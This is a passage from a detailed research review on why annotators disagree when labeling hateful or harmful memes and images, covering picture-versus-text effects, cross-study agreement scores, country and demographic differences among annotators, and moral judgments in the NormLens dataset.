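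The gender result is tentative, as Jiang and Vosoughi acknowledge. They made nine comparisons, and if these were independent, there would be a 37% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance. A strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. The study found no difference for age or race, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because 100 profiles with five votes each could easily miss a modest effect.

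Agreement on gender was about the same for the whole profile as for the pictures alone, and Jiang and Vosoughi infer that people who saw the whole profile relied mostly on the pictures. The inference is plausible, though two groups can agree equally often while making different guesses. It also may not apply to memes. A profile photograph can be enough to judge someone's gender, whereas the insult in a hateful meme may be in neither the image nor the text alone.

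The closest test that involves harm used videos. For *MuSeD* (2025), annotators labeled 400 Spanish-language videos from TikTok and BitChute as sexist or not. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose consistently when annotators had all of a video's modalities, which supports the idea that pictures provide helpful context.

Annotators' verdicts also changed between tasks. In a subsample from BitChute, a lightly moderated platform, they marked 88% of videos as sexist in one task and 94% in the task that used the full video. These percentages match 29 and 31 out of 33, so the difference may be only two videos.

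Full videos were still difficult in some respects. In discussions with the team, annotators named two main difficulties, implicit sexism and contradictions between verbal and nonverbal content. A video also provides more information than a picture, and tone of voice may have provided much of the clarification. If the same people judged a video more than once, seeing it again could by itself have raised agreement.

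In *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes*, Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) came close to comparing disagreement about a meme's text with disagreement about the whole meme. Three annotators first looked for propaganda techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear, in the text of each of 950 memes. The whole team then discussed every example and agreed on a list of techniques in the text. The annotators only then saw the full meme, along with this list, and looked for techniques that depended on the picture.

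This order let annotators concentrate on what the picture added, but agreement in the two rounds can't be compared fairly, because annotators started the second round from answers the team had already settled. Most differences in the study arose because one annotator had overlooked a technique that another had spotted. Real disputes were rare, and the team discarded only five memes over disputes it could not resolve. A picture gives annotators more to overlook, so it could lower agreement even if everyone would accept the same reading once someone pointed it out.

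There appears to be no published study in which comparable annotators judge whether the same memes are harmful, with and without the picture.

### Can agreement scores from different datasets settle it?

Without a direct test, published agreement scores for memes and for text allow only a rough comparison, because the studies differ in their annotators, labels and material. In *Dissecting the Meme Magic*, Ling, AbuHilal and colleagues (2021) asked six annotators to label 100 memes from a 4chan board known for hateful content, and Fleiss' kappa for "hateful" was 0.33. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three trained native speakers classify each of 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral from the text alone, and kappa was 0.50. Going by these two figures alone, annotators seem to disagree more about memes.

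Comparing other studies would give a different answer. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.28 for whether a meme was sexist, based on 3,984 memes from the EXIST 2025 project, each judged by six annotators. But for *MOMENTA* (2021), annotators rating the harmfulness of memes reached about 0.68 on each of two collections. For text alone, Botelho and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.45 for personal attacks (Wulczyn and colleagues, 2017) and a kappa of 0.54 for hate in Italian tweets about immigrants (Sanguinetti and colleagues, 2018).

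| Study or dataset | What annotators judged | Question | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHS150K | Tweet with picture | Type of attack, if any | 0.15 |
| EXIST 2025 | Meme | Sexist? | 0.28 |
| Ling and colleagues | Meme | Hateful? | 0.33 |
| Botelho and colleagues | Tweet with picture | Hate (exact label unclear) | 0.40 |
| MAMI | Meme | Misogynous? | 0.58 |
| *MOMENTA* | Meme | How harmful? | 0.68 |
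| Kiela and colleagues | Meme | Hateful? | 0.68 |
| *AHA-Memes* | Meme | Hateful? | 0.91 |
| Wulczyn and colleagues | Text | Personal attack? | 0.45 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Text | Hateful, offensive or neutral? | 0.50 |
| Sanguinetti and colleagues | Text | Hateful? | 0.54 |
| Röttger and colleagues | Text | Hateful? | 0.15 to 0.78 |

The scores for text all fall within the range of scores for items with pictures. More importantly, scores vary just as much when the material stays the same.

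Ling and colleagues provide a striking example. The six annotators who reached only 0.33 on "hateful" reached 0.81 on "racist" for the same 100 memes. The pictures were identical, so the gap must come from the question, including how often annotators answered yes to it. Ling and colleagues suggest that annotators from different cultural backgrounds understood "hateful" differently. (Half of the widely shared memes in the sample also had no words at all, so the 0.33 isn't purely a score for image-text items.)

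Annotators also tend to agree less when questions are more detailed. In MAMI, kappa falls from 0.58 for misogyny to 0.34 for its finer categories, according to *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026). In EXIST 2025, it falls from 0.28 to about 0.19 when annotators have to decide whether a meme promotes sexism or portrays and condemns it.

Preparation can affect agreement even more. In a trial for *MOMENTA*, annotators rated the harmfulness of 200 memes, and kappa was 0.24 for one half and 0.27 for the other. After they discussed their disagreements and labeled the same memes again, kappa rose to 0.70 and 0.71. The second round was not independent, since the annotators had just discussed those memes. But kappa was almost as high for the full collections, so the discussion seems to have given them a standard they could apply to new memes.

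Agreement can also vary between groups of annotators who follow the same rules. Tonneau and colleagues used one protocol for all their tweets and assigned a different group of three annotators to each language or country. Kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. It was 0.42 for English tweets in general and 0.64 for tweets from the United States, although both samples were in English and the annotators judged no pictures in either. This gap of 0.22 is larger than the gap between Tonneau and colleagues' overall score and Ling and colleagues' score for "hateful".

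Some teams remove difficult items during annotation. *Text or Image?* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.8 for memes, but its annotators could discard samples. This option was meant to exclude irrelevant or invalid memes, but annotators may also have used it on some they found hard to judge.

Differences in how common hateful items are also distort the comparison. For *AHA-Memes*, an AI model searched 71,000 memes for likely hate before the annotators started, and 37% of the memes they labeled were hateful. In Tonneau and colleagues' sample of ordinary tweets, only 0.29% were. To see how much this could matter, suppose two annotators each recognize 80% of hateful items, flag 2% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently.

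| Share of items that are hateful | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 86% | 0.66 |
| 0.29% | 96% | 0.08 |

The annotators are equally skilled in both rows, yet kappa is close to zero in the second. Tonneau and colleagues' overall kappa is well above 0.08 partly because it also covers the distinction between offensive and neutral tweets, and offensive tweets are more common than hateful ones. The problem is clearer in their scam labels, where annotators agreed more than 97% of the time but the average kappa across languages was 0.25.

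Averaging more published scores would not remove these differences. For instance, researchers usually collect memes by searching for hateful material, so a large review would still compare memes from one kind of sample with text from another.

### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would need posts whose words and picture can be separated. Captioned photographs already allow this. In most memes the words are part of the image file, which is why Dimitrov and colleagues could not run a round with pictures only. A team could rebuild each meme from a clean picture and a typed caption, as Kiela and colleagues did. The team should draw one random sample from a platform, to measure disagreement about ordinary posts, and a second sample with many posts that are likely to be hateful. It should also keep every post that annotators disagree about.

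The team would then divide the posts into three sets and randomly assign annotators to three groups. Each group would see every version, but nobody would see the same post twice:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Text only | Picture only | Both |
| Group B | Picture only | Both | Text only |
| Group C | Both | Text only | Picture only |

All three groups would use the same labels and guidelines. The team would need to decide carefully whether to tell annotators that some posts have lost their picture. Annotators who are told may imagine a picture, and those who aren't may treat an incomplete joke as complete. The team could also randomize this instruction and check whether it affects the results.

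After labeling a post, annotators would answer short questions about who it concerns and whether its maker endorses its message. Without these answers, the results would be easy to misread, because agreement on the label can fall even when a picture makes the meaning clearer. For example, annotators who see only the words "love the way you smell today" will probably all call them harmless. If the words appear over a picture of a skunk, annotators may all recognize the insult but disagree about whether it is bad enough to count as harmful.

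| What the picture does | Agreement on meaning | Agreement on label |
|---|---|---|
| Adds readings | Falls | Usually falls |
| Removes readings | Rises | Usually rises |
| Reveals an insult of debatable severity | Rises | Falls |

The main measure should be the share of annotator pairs who agree on each post, compared between the post's versions. Kappa would be a poor substitute because it also depends on how many posts annotators call hateful, which pictures may change. A few weeks later, some annotators should judge some of the same posts again in the same version. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from individual annotators being inconsistent, and whether pictures increase that inconsistency.

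The experiment would not have to be large. Suppose that with ten votes per version, the change in pairwise agreement from text alone to text with its image has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across posts. An 80% chance of detecting an average change of 5 points would then require about (2.8 × 25 / 5)² = 196 posts. Two hundred posts in three versions with ten votes each come to 6,000 judgments, half as many as Röttger and colleagues collected to compare their three sets of instructions.

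The average effect of pictures on disagreement could be near zero even if some pictures greatly reduce disagreement among annotators and others greatly increase it. The team would need roughly 200 posts for each kind of picture to find out which kinds increase disagreement and which reduce it.

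## How does an annotator's own background change the label?

An annotator's background most obviously affects whether they recognize a meme's references and which norms they use to judge it. These effects can be hard to tell apart, because an annotator who misses a reference and one with more tolerant norms may both label the meme "harmless".

### Missing a reference or holding a different norm

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) showed the same memes to annotators in five countries. Germany was the only country where most annotators called a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" hate speech. Police in Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints from New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offenses, which set off a bitter argument about refugees. A German who remembers that night may read the caption as an attack on refugees, while someone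 who has never heard of it sees a remark about a party.

The most likely explanation is that annotators in other countries did not know about the events, but the team did not ask whether they had heard of them. Some may have recognized the reference and found the joke acceptable.

A second example from the same project looks more like a difference in norms. An annotator with ties to both the United States and India explained that a meme about a father would be insulting in India, where a father is a patriarch who may discipline his children. Americans expect parents to follow society's rules about how to treat children. People in both countries understand the meme's reference, but they differ on how much deference a father deserves.

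To tell the two effects apart, researchers could give some annotators a short note explaining the reference. The note should bring the labels of annotators who lacked this knowledge closer to those of people who already had it, but change little for annotators who held a different norm. Letting annotators answer "I don't know", as Bui and colleagues did, is a weaker test because someone who has never heard of the Cologne assaults has no reason to suspect that the caption has a second meaning.

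### The same memes in five countries

Bui and colleagues took captions from a website where people add their own words to popular pictures. They chose 45 pictures on religion, nationality, ethnicity, transgender people and two political issues, feminism and law enforcement. They used an AI model to help find captions that seemed harmless alone but hateful alongside a description of the picture. They dropped captions with wordplay because it translates badly. Native speakers corrected machine translations into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and the team put the new captions on the original pictures. This gave them 300 memes, each in five languages.

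The team recruited 445 annotators who were native speakers, had spent most of their lives in the relevant country and felt they belonged to one culture. They all read a United Nations definition of hate speech. At least five people in each country judged each meme, and the team used the majority label as that country's label.

| Country | Annotators | Memes called hate speech | Alpha within the country |
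|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 105 | 51% | 0.47 |
| Germany | 103 | 59% | 0.45 |
| Mexico | 101 | 55% | 0.39 |
| India | 66 | 60% | 0.40 |
| China | 70 | 63% | 0.43 |

All five countries gave the same verdict on 44% of the memes. One country dissented on 30%, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 26%. Bui and colleagues report that two countries agreed on 74% of memes on average, ranging from 67% for the United States and India to 78% for the United States and Germany. (The three shares imply an average closer to 72%, so one of these figures is probably slightly off.)

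Annotators in the United States and India reached different verdicts on 33% of the memes, but India's share of hateful verdicts was only 9 points higher. About 21% of the memes must therefore have been judged hateful only in India, and about 12% only in the United States. A lower threshold in India could explain the first group but not the second, so the disagreement is not just a matter of one country being stricter.

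Agreement also depended on the subject, averaging 78% for religion and 61% for the category labeled LGBTQ+. The LGBTQ+ figure is less certain because the category contained only 19 memes, all on transgender topics. Labels from the United States and China matched on 8 of them (42%), so two or three different labels would change that percentage noticeably.

To find out why verdicts differed, the team asked seven people to explain the memes on which the United States and India disagreed. All seven spoke Hindi and English, had been born in one of the two countries and lived in the other. The researchers sorted their written answers into six themes, four of which they considered cultural:

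| Themes | Share of reasons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity around minorities; social norms and values | 53.6% | Mocking a brown person targets a minority in the United States but not in India |
| Historical and political context; stereotypes that exist in only one country | 31.0% | A stereotype about Asians is familiar in the United States and unknown in India |
| Ambiguity | 10.3% | It is unclear whether job interviewers count as a protected group |
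| Language error | 5.2% | The Hindi translation suggests another meaning |

The themes do not divide cleanly into differences in norms and gaps in knowledge, but the first row mostly describes norms and the second mostly knowledge, which would make norms the more common reason. One explanation filed under history was that Cold War politics made it more acceptable for Americans to condemn Chinese communism as evil, which is a difference in norms. An annotator from elsewhere, though, might not know whether brown people are a minority in a given country.

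The seven were also explaining other people's votes, as the linguists did in Sandri and colleagues' study of tweets. They knew the two countries had disagreed, which encouraged them to look for cultural explanations. Some of those disagreements may have depended only on which five volunteers voted, since different volunteers could have produced the opposite majority.

### How much does country add?

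Bui and colleagues estimated how often two groups of annotators agree when nationality is ignored. For each meme, they drew two groups at random from all five countries and compared the groups' majority labels. They repeated this 30,000 times, and the groups agreed 79% of the time on average.

Majorities in groups formed at random, without regard to nationality, differed on about 21% of memes, compared with 26% for groups from different countries. By this measure, country adds about five points of disagreement on average, and about 12 between the United States and India. For three pairs of countries, all including Germany, agreement was not significantly lower than between the random groups.

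Five points is probably too low, because the random groups already contain several cultures. If Indians and Americans disagree about a meme, a group that includes both will split, and its majority will depend on who was drawn. A better baseline would be two separate groups from the same country, but each country has only about five votes per meme, which is too few to divide into two groups.

To estimate roughly how often such groups would agree, suppose each meme has its own probability of drawing a "hate" vote, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, chosen to match the average within-country alpha of 0.43. Two new groups of five from the same country would then agree on about 83% of memes. Country would account for roughly nine percentage points of disagreement, and 17 points would remain between groups from the same country.

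But not all of those nine points would be due to culture. About 30% of the American annotators were under 30, compared with 76% of the Mexicans. About 60% of the Chinese annotators had a master's degree or doctorate, compared with 17% of the Americans. Annotators in each country also read the memes in that country's language, so small shifts in translation count as differences between countries. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that country is a crude proxy for culture, especially in a place as diverse as India, and that people who take paid surveys online may not be typical of their country.

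The memes came from one mainly English-language website. Memes from Indian or Chinese sites would contain other references, which might puzzle American annotators as much as the reference to Cologne apparently puzzled everyone outside Germany.

Studies of text also show wide disagreement among people who share a background. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) had three annotators from each Arabic dialect community judge comments from their own community. In one dialect group, one annotator called 33% of the comments sexist and another called 55% sexist. That 22-point spread is wider than the 12-point gap between the American and Chinese verdicts in *Multi3Hate*, although those are majority verdicts, which naturally vary less than individual ones.

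Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge tweets containing slurs that some people in those communities have reclaimed. Agreement was low, with alpha ranging from 0.06 to 0.21. The tweets often gave no clue about who was speaking, and in interviews annotators traced their views to their own experiences with the words. The study had only 21 annotators, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, so it can't describe whole communities, but it suggests that recruiting annotators from the targeted group won't by itself settle what a slur means.

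### Which country's verdicts do AI models match?

A model used to moderate memes worldwide may match people's judgments better in some countries than in others. Bui and colleagues tested five vision-language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by asking them in English whether each meme was hate speech. They tested each model on all five language versions of the memes, with and without the caption typed into the question, for a total of 50 settings. The model's answers matched American labels best in 42 settings. They matched Indian labels worst in 30 settings and Chinese labels worst in 19.

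On English memes, GPT-4o matched the American verdict 75.8% of the time and the Indian verdict 63.1%. German annotators matched the American verdict 78% of the time, and American annotators matched the Indian verdict 67%. GPT-4o's answers thus resembled those of a somewhat less consistent group of Americans.

Some of the gap could come from noise in the labels. Annotators in India agreed with one another less than annotators in the United States did, which makes their majority label less stable and harder for any model to match. But noise cannot explain the whole pattern, because Mexican annotators agreed least of all, yet GPT-4o matched them better than it matched Indian annotators.

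Asking the question in the local language did not significantly improve the match with that country's labels. Naming the country in the question did not help either. For example, adding "in Germany" to the question about German memes lowered GPT-4o's match with German labels by 2.0 points, though the drop was not statistically significant.

Training on local labels worked better. A smaller model, Qwen2-VL 7B, matched Indian verdicts 62.3% of the time before training and 69.4% after training on Indian labels. Training it on Chinese labels instead helped almost as much, raising the figure to 68.8%. Each country's own labels worked best, but they beat the next best country's by only 0.1 to 1.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from something the countries' labels had in common, and training on them may have made the model better at the task in general.

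Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, on memes created in six languages. They report that asking questions in the meme's language and giving one worked example per label improved detection overall. But the language of the question barely affected Gemini, and GPT-4o mini did worse on average in the meme's language when it was given no examples. It tended to react to sensitive words even when the meme was harmless or sarcastic.

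Wang and colleagues conclude that models converge toward Western norms. They drew their memes from separate datasets, each labeled by its own annotators, so they could not compare labels from several countries on the same meme. The models in both studies are now out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the *Multi3Hate* test on current ones.

### Age, gender and ethnicity

Background also varies within a country. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) studied annotators in the United States and Britain for a dataset called DIVE. It contains 1,000 prompts, such as "Beautiful secretary", each paired with a picture that an AI model generated from it. Unlike a meme's caption, the prompt is a request, and no person chose the picture to convey a stance. The team also could not separate annotators' reactions to the prompt from their reactions to the picture.

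The pairs came from a public contest in which people tried to get unsafe pictures out of harmless-looking prompts. The team selected 450 pairs for bias, 300 for sexual content and 250 for violence, favoring those on which earlier annotators had disagreed. It then recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, generation and ethnicity. After quality checks, 637 annotators remained, most of whom had judged about 50 pairs. They scored how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought other people would find it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely).

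| Group | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Aged 18 to 27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28 to 43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |

These differences are statistically significant but small when comparing any two individuals. A randomly chosen woman would give a higher score than a comparable man about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure is 57% for a Black annotator compared with a White one, and 50.3% for someone in the youngest group compared with someone in the oldest. With nearly 32,000 responses, even a difference as small as the one between these age groups can be statistically significant.

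The gaps shrank when annotators considered whether other people might object. The difference between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09, and the difference between Black and White annotators fell from 0.43 to 0.20. This suggests that many men and White annotators knew others might object to a picture but did not object themselves, so the groups may differ more in norms than in knowledge.

Groups may also use the scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, warn that some people choose only the ends of a scale while others cluster around a few scores. A group's higher average may therefore reflect a habit of using high numbers rather than a stronger sense of harm.

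Some patterns became visible only when characteristics such as age and race were combined. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means the group has a somewhat distinct view. The ratio was 1.04 for the youngest generation and 1.12 for Black annotators, but 1.38 for young Black annotators. Even within that last group, agreement was only 0.33 on a scale like alpha's, so its members still disagreed a great deal.

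The ethnic categories were also broad. The East Asian group included people who had registered as Middle Eastern, and the South Asian group included Southeast Asians. This grouping would have hidden any differences between, say, Iranian and Japanese annotators.

### How groups compared with trained annotators

For every pair, the team also had labels from five annotators trained in safety policy. The clearest difference concerned bias, where the diverse annotators often saw harm in pictures that the trained ones had judged safe. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, break this down by group:

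- **Bias:** Black annotators were closest to the trained annotators. The two younger generations saw bias that both the oldest group and the trained annotators did not.
- **Sexual content:** Latinx annotators differed most from the trained annotators and were the least likely to flag what those annotators had flagged.
- **Violence:** Black annotators gave the most high scores, often to pictures that trained annotators had called safe. Women also flagged pictures that men and trained annotators had not.

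This paper is an earlier report on the same annotators as the 2025 paper, so it can't count as a second study that confirms the results. Although it looks like a pilot for DIVE, its group averages are identical to those in the 2025 paper.

How the team chose its pairs also affects the comparison. In the original contest data, all five trained annotators had called 44% of the pairs unsafe. In the 1,000 pairs the team selected, that share was under 6%, while in 37% all five had said "safe" even though the person who submitted the pair thought it unsafe. The diverse annotators therefore had many chances to flag pairs the trained ones had passed, but few chances to pass pairs the trained ones had flagged. The comparison also used the higher of each person's two scores, which makes a pair look more harmful.

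Nobody recorded the trained annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. Their policy training could explain the differences, but so could their backgrounds.

A separate simulation, which did not use the trained annotators, repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then looked for pairs that only one side would usually flag. Of the 450 bias pairs, the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups would each flag 24 to 28 that the rest would pass. Those pairs are about 6% of the total, so changing who judges would leave most verdicts the same.

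### Can a model take a group's view?

Rastogi and colleagues also asked a small AI model, a version of Gemma, to score the pairs from the viewpoint of each of the 30 groups. They compared its scores with the human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank items identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.024 when the prompt mentioned no group and 0.23 when it did. Adding examples of human ratings to the prompt made almost no difference.

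This looks like a large gain from a low base, but part of it may have come from explaining the rating scale. Only the prompts that named a group included the explanation that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. The first prompt gave the range from 0 to 4 without defining either end. Running it again with the explanation would show how much of the gain came from explaining the scale.

The results also don't show that the model captured any particular group's view, because the correlations were similar for all groups, between about 0.21 and 0.25. A fairer test would check whether scores generated from the viewpoint of, for example, older Latinx men matched those men's own scores better than young White women's.

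### Who sees misogyny in Italian memes?

Like DIVE, the Italian project *MAMITA* (Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues, 2025) recorded information about its annotators, but its images were memes. It collected 1,880 of them using search terms such as "wife", "kitchen" and various insults. Between 4 and 10 of its 231 volunteers judged whether each meme was misogynous and, if so, how intensely. The volunteers also reported their age, gender, education, politics, religion, sensitivity to misogyny and sense of their own social standing.

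The annotators' alpha was 0.43, and they were unanimous on 43% of the memes. Five experts, with three labeling each meme, reached a kappa of 0.75, though they worked from shared definitions.

Women rated misogynous memes as more intense than men did, with averages of 5.07 and 4.29. The gender difference in DIVE is in the same direction. Fersini and colleagues give a p-value of about 10⁻⁴³, which is almost certainly too small. The test seems to treat every rating as independent, but each volunteer rated up to 40 memes, and one person's ratings tend to be similar.

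Age mattered more than in DIVE, and in the opposite direction. Compared with people aged 18 to 24, the odds of calling a meme misogynous were 1.24 times as high at ages 25 to 34 and 1.52 times as high at ages 45 to 54. If the youngest group called half of the memes misogynous, the second of those figures would mean about 60% for the older group. (Fersini and colleagues also report a p-value of 7.10 for age, which must be a misprint, since a p-value can't exceed 1.)

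The two studies differ in country, subject and recruitment, so their contrasting results could both be right. Older Italians may object more to memes about women, while young Americans and Britons may notice slightly more harm in a mixed set of generated pictures. It is therefore risky to assume that sensitivity to harm generally rises or falls with age.

Volunteers who placed themselves higher on the social ladder gave slightly higher intensity scores. The correlation was 0.21, so social standing accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the scores.

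### Does background predict what one person will say?

Differences this small raise the serious objection that an annotator's demographic group is a poor predictor of how that person will label an item. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual behavior from a group average the ecological fallacy.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested the objection on 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 Americans gave to online comments. Their AI model learned each annotator's habits from that person's earlier labels. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, another version assigned people to groups at random.

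The model predicted labels no better with annotators' real groups than with random ones. For women, its F1 score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. None of the differences between the versions was statistically significant for any group.

Several other studies of text agree that demographic effects are modest:

- Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, found that demographics explained about 8% of the variance in whether annotators called tweets sexist. The content of the tweet mattered much more.
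- In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, annotators further to the right were more likely to label content as hate speech, but the correlation was only about 0.14.
- For *Beyond Demographics* (2025), researchers trained language models to predict individuals' judgments. Adding gender, age, race and education did not significantly help, while training on a person's own past labels helped considerably.

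One reply is that demographics have little to add in these tests, because a model that has seen 20 of someone's labels can already predict how strict that person is, whatever the reason. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group averages can still serve as a starting guess about a person who has not labeled anything yet. They add that single attributes may be too coarse, which fits the pattern among young Black annotators in DIVE. They also suggest that group membership might matter more for content about those groups than for toxic comments in general.

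An average over many items can also hide a large effect on a few. Nationality seems to have determined how people judged the Cologne meme, but it would explain little of the variation in a collection of ordinary jokes.

A weak effect on individuals can also become a strong effect on majority labels. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another would call a certain meme hateful. Guessing a person's vote from their group would be right only 55% of the time. The majority verdicts of larger and larger panels, however, drift far apart:

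| Annotators per panel | Chance the first group's verdict is "hateful" | Chance the second group's is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |

So a project can have good reason to recruit from several groups even if group membership poorly predicts any single vote. Publishing the label distribution would show how small the difference between groups is, because readers would see 45% and 55% instead of two opposite verdicts.

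Values seem more informative than demographics for understanding individuals. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used a language model to write a short description of each annotator's values, based on examples of that person's ratings. These descriptions predicted other ratings better than demographics did. This is partly because they were based on the person's own judgments, but the descriptions could also show why two people of the same age, gender and country disagree.

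Most datasets can't support either kind of analysis. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half of the datasets it covered, 78 in all, report no annotator demographics. Thirty-three report gender, 33 report age, and only three report political leanings.

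## Why do people judge an action differently when its setting is shown in a picture?

An annotator judging a meme has to work out what its maker meant. Studies of moral judgment often use a simpler task, in which annotators see a picture of a setting and a few words describing an action, such as "reading a book", and decide whether the action would be acceptable there. In one such collection, annotators disagreed about more than half of the items, although many of the disagreements seem to be about what the picture shows rather than about right and wrong.

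### Norms that a setting can overturn

Reading a book is fine on a sofa but wrong while driving. Researchers call a norm defeasible if context can strengthen, weaken or overturn it. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses the reading example to introduce NormLens, a collection of about 2,200 picture-action pairs.

A written description such as "reading a book while driving" usually states the detail that matters, so annotators have little to interpret. Suppose they instead see a photograph of a woman in a driver's seat with a book open on the steering wheel. One annotator notices the road outside the window and calls the action wrong, while another notices the handbrake and decides that she has parked. They share a norm about driving but disagree about the facts. Two others may agree that she is waiting at a red light but disagree about whether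 reading a few lines there is acceptable, which is a difference in norms.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also say in *MM-MoralBench* that text tends to state a moral action outright, while a viewer first has to find the relevant cues in a picture. But as with memes, a picture can also show what the words leave unclear, such as whether someone "reading a book in the car" is the driver or a passenger.

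Han and colleagues wanted people's judgment to depend on the picture, so they favored actions that are neutral by themselves, such as taking a photo, giving a speech or using a laptop. They avoided actions like stealing a purse, which is wrong almost anywhere. The approach resembles the benign confounders in the Hateful Memes dataset, where the same caption can be an insult or a compliment depending on the image.

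A test with GPT-4 in 2023 suggests that they succeeded. Without the pictures, the model mostly called the actions acceptable. It matched the annotators on 97% of the situations they had unanimously called okay, but on only 31% of those they had called wrong and 2% of those they had called impossible. When another model described each picture for it, GPT-4 matched them on 74% of the okay situations, 62% of the wrong ones and 89% of the impossible ones.

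### Wrong, okay or impossible

Han and colleagues found that people had trouble inventing varied situations, so they used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to generate them. They gave it 15,000 descriptions of existing pictures. For each one, they prompted it to name actions that would be fine in that setting and a contrasting setting where each action would be wrong. For "two people seated together on a sofa", it might suggest reading a book, which would be wrong while driving a car.

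ChatGPT then screened its own proposals twice, removing actions that were impossible in the contrasting setting and actions that it now rated acceptable there. For each remaining setting, the team searched 1.4 million picture descriptions for the closest match and used the matching picture. They limited settings that came up too often, such as funerals and hospitals, and drew about 2,200 pairs at random.

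Five annotators judged whether the action in each pair was morally inappropriate, morally appropriate or physically impossible, and each explained their choice in a sentence or so. Another worker then read each explanation, and the team kept the judgment only if that worker agreed with it.

| Verdicts that remained | Situations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All okay | 350 | 16% |
| All impossible | 397 | 18% |
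| All wrong | 187 | 8% |
| Okay and impossible | 376 | 17% |
| Wrong and impossible | 351 | 16% |
| Wrong and okay | 322 | 15% |
| All three | 230 | 10% |

Annotators were unanimous on 934 situations, split two ways on 1,049 and split three ways on 230. In 727 (69%) of the two-way splits, some annotators chose "impossible", while the other 322 were between "wrong" and "okay". Much of the apparent moral disagreement may therefore be about what the scene contains or permits. For example, two annotators with the same views on reading could choose different labels if one sees no book within reach and the other imagines that somebody brought one.

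The figure of 322 situations underestimates moral disagreement because it leaves out the three-way splits, which also include both "wrong" and "okay". With those included, annotators disagreed about whether the action was acceptable in 552 situations, or a quarter of the collection.

Some disagreements about whether an action is "impossible" may also be disagreements about norms. For example, one annotator considers it rude to read a book during a concert, another finds it okay, and a third considers it impractical. Reading at a concert is physically possible, so the third annotator seems to have used "impossible" for something people don't normally do. The team used the word in a similarly loose way in its instructions to AI models, which classed preparing for an exam in a gym as impossible because a gym is not a place to study. The annotators' written explanations are public, so someone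 could sort the 727 splits into disagreements about facts, norms and the meaning of "impossible".

Unanimity among five people is also a strict standard. If each annotator had a 5% chance of making a mistake on a clear situation, at least one of the five would make one 23% of the time. Some of the two-way splits probably consist of four careful votes and one mistake.

### What the check on explanations removed

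The check was meant to catch mistakes of this kind. Han and colleagues' example is an annotator who approves of reading while driving because "reading a book is always great". Based on the published averages, the check appears to have removed about 9% of judgments from the unanimous and two-way situations.

But the form asked workers whether they agreed with the statement, and a worker could disagree with an explanation because it was nonsense or because they held a different norm. The check could have removed some reasonable minority views. If four annotators called an action okay and the worker rejected the fifth annotator's reason for calling it wrong, the remaining judgments would be unanimous.

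The averages limit how large this effect could be. The check removed about 390 judgments from the 934 unanimous situations. Even if each of these was the only dissent in a different situation, more than 540 of the 934 would have been unanimous before the check. The true share of situations on which all five annotators agreed was therefore between 25% and 42%. A second worker could have reduced the uncertainty by reading the rejected explanations and separating the careless ones from the merely unpopular.

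### Can a model supply the moral verdicts?

ChatGPT had labeled every situation in NormLens as wrong during screening, but Han and colleagues report that people judged more than 70% of them okay or impossible. That share depends on how one counts disagreements among annotators. It was 80% among situations where annotators were unanimous, but at least one annotator said "wrong" in 49% of all situations.

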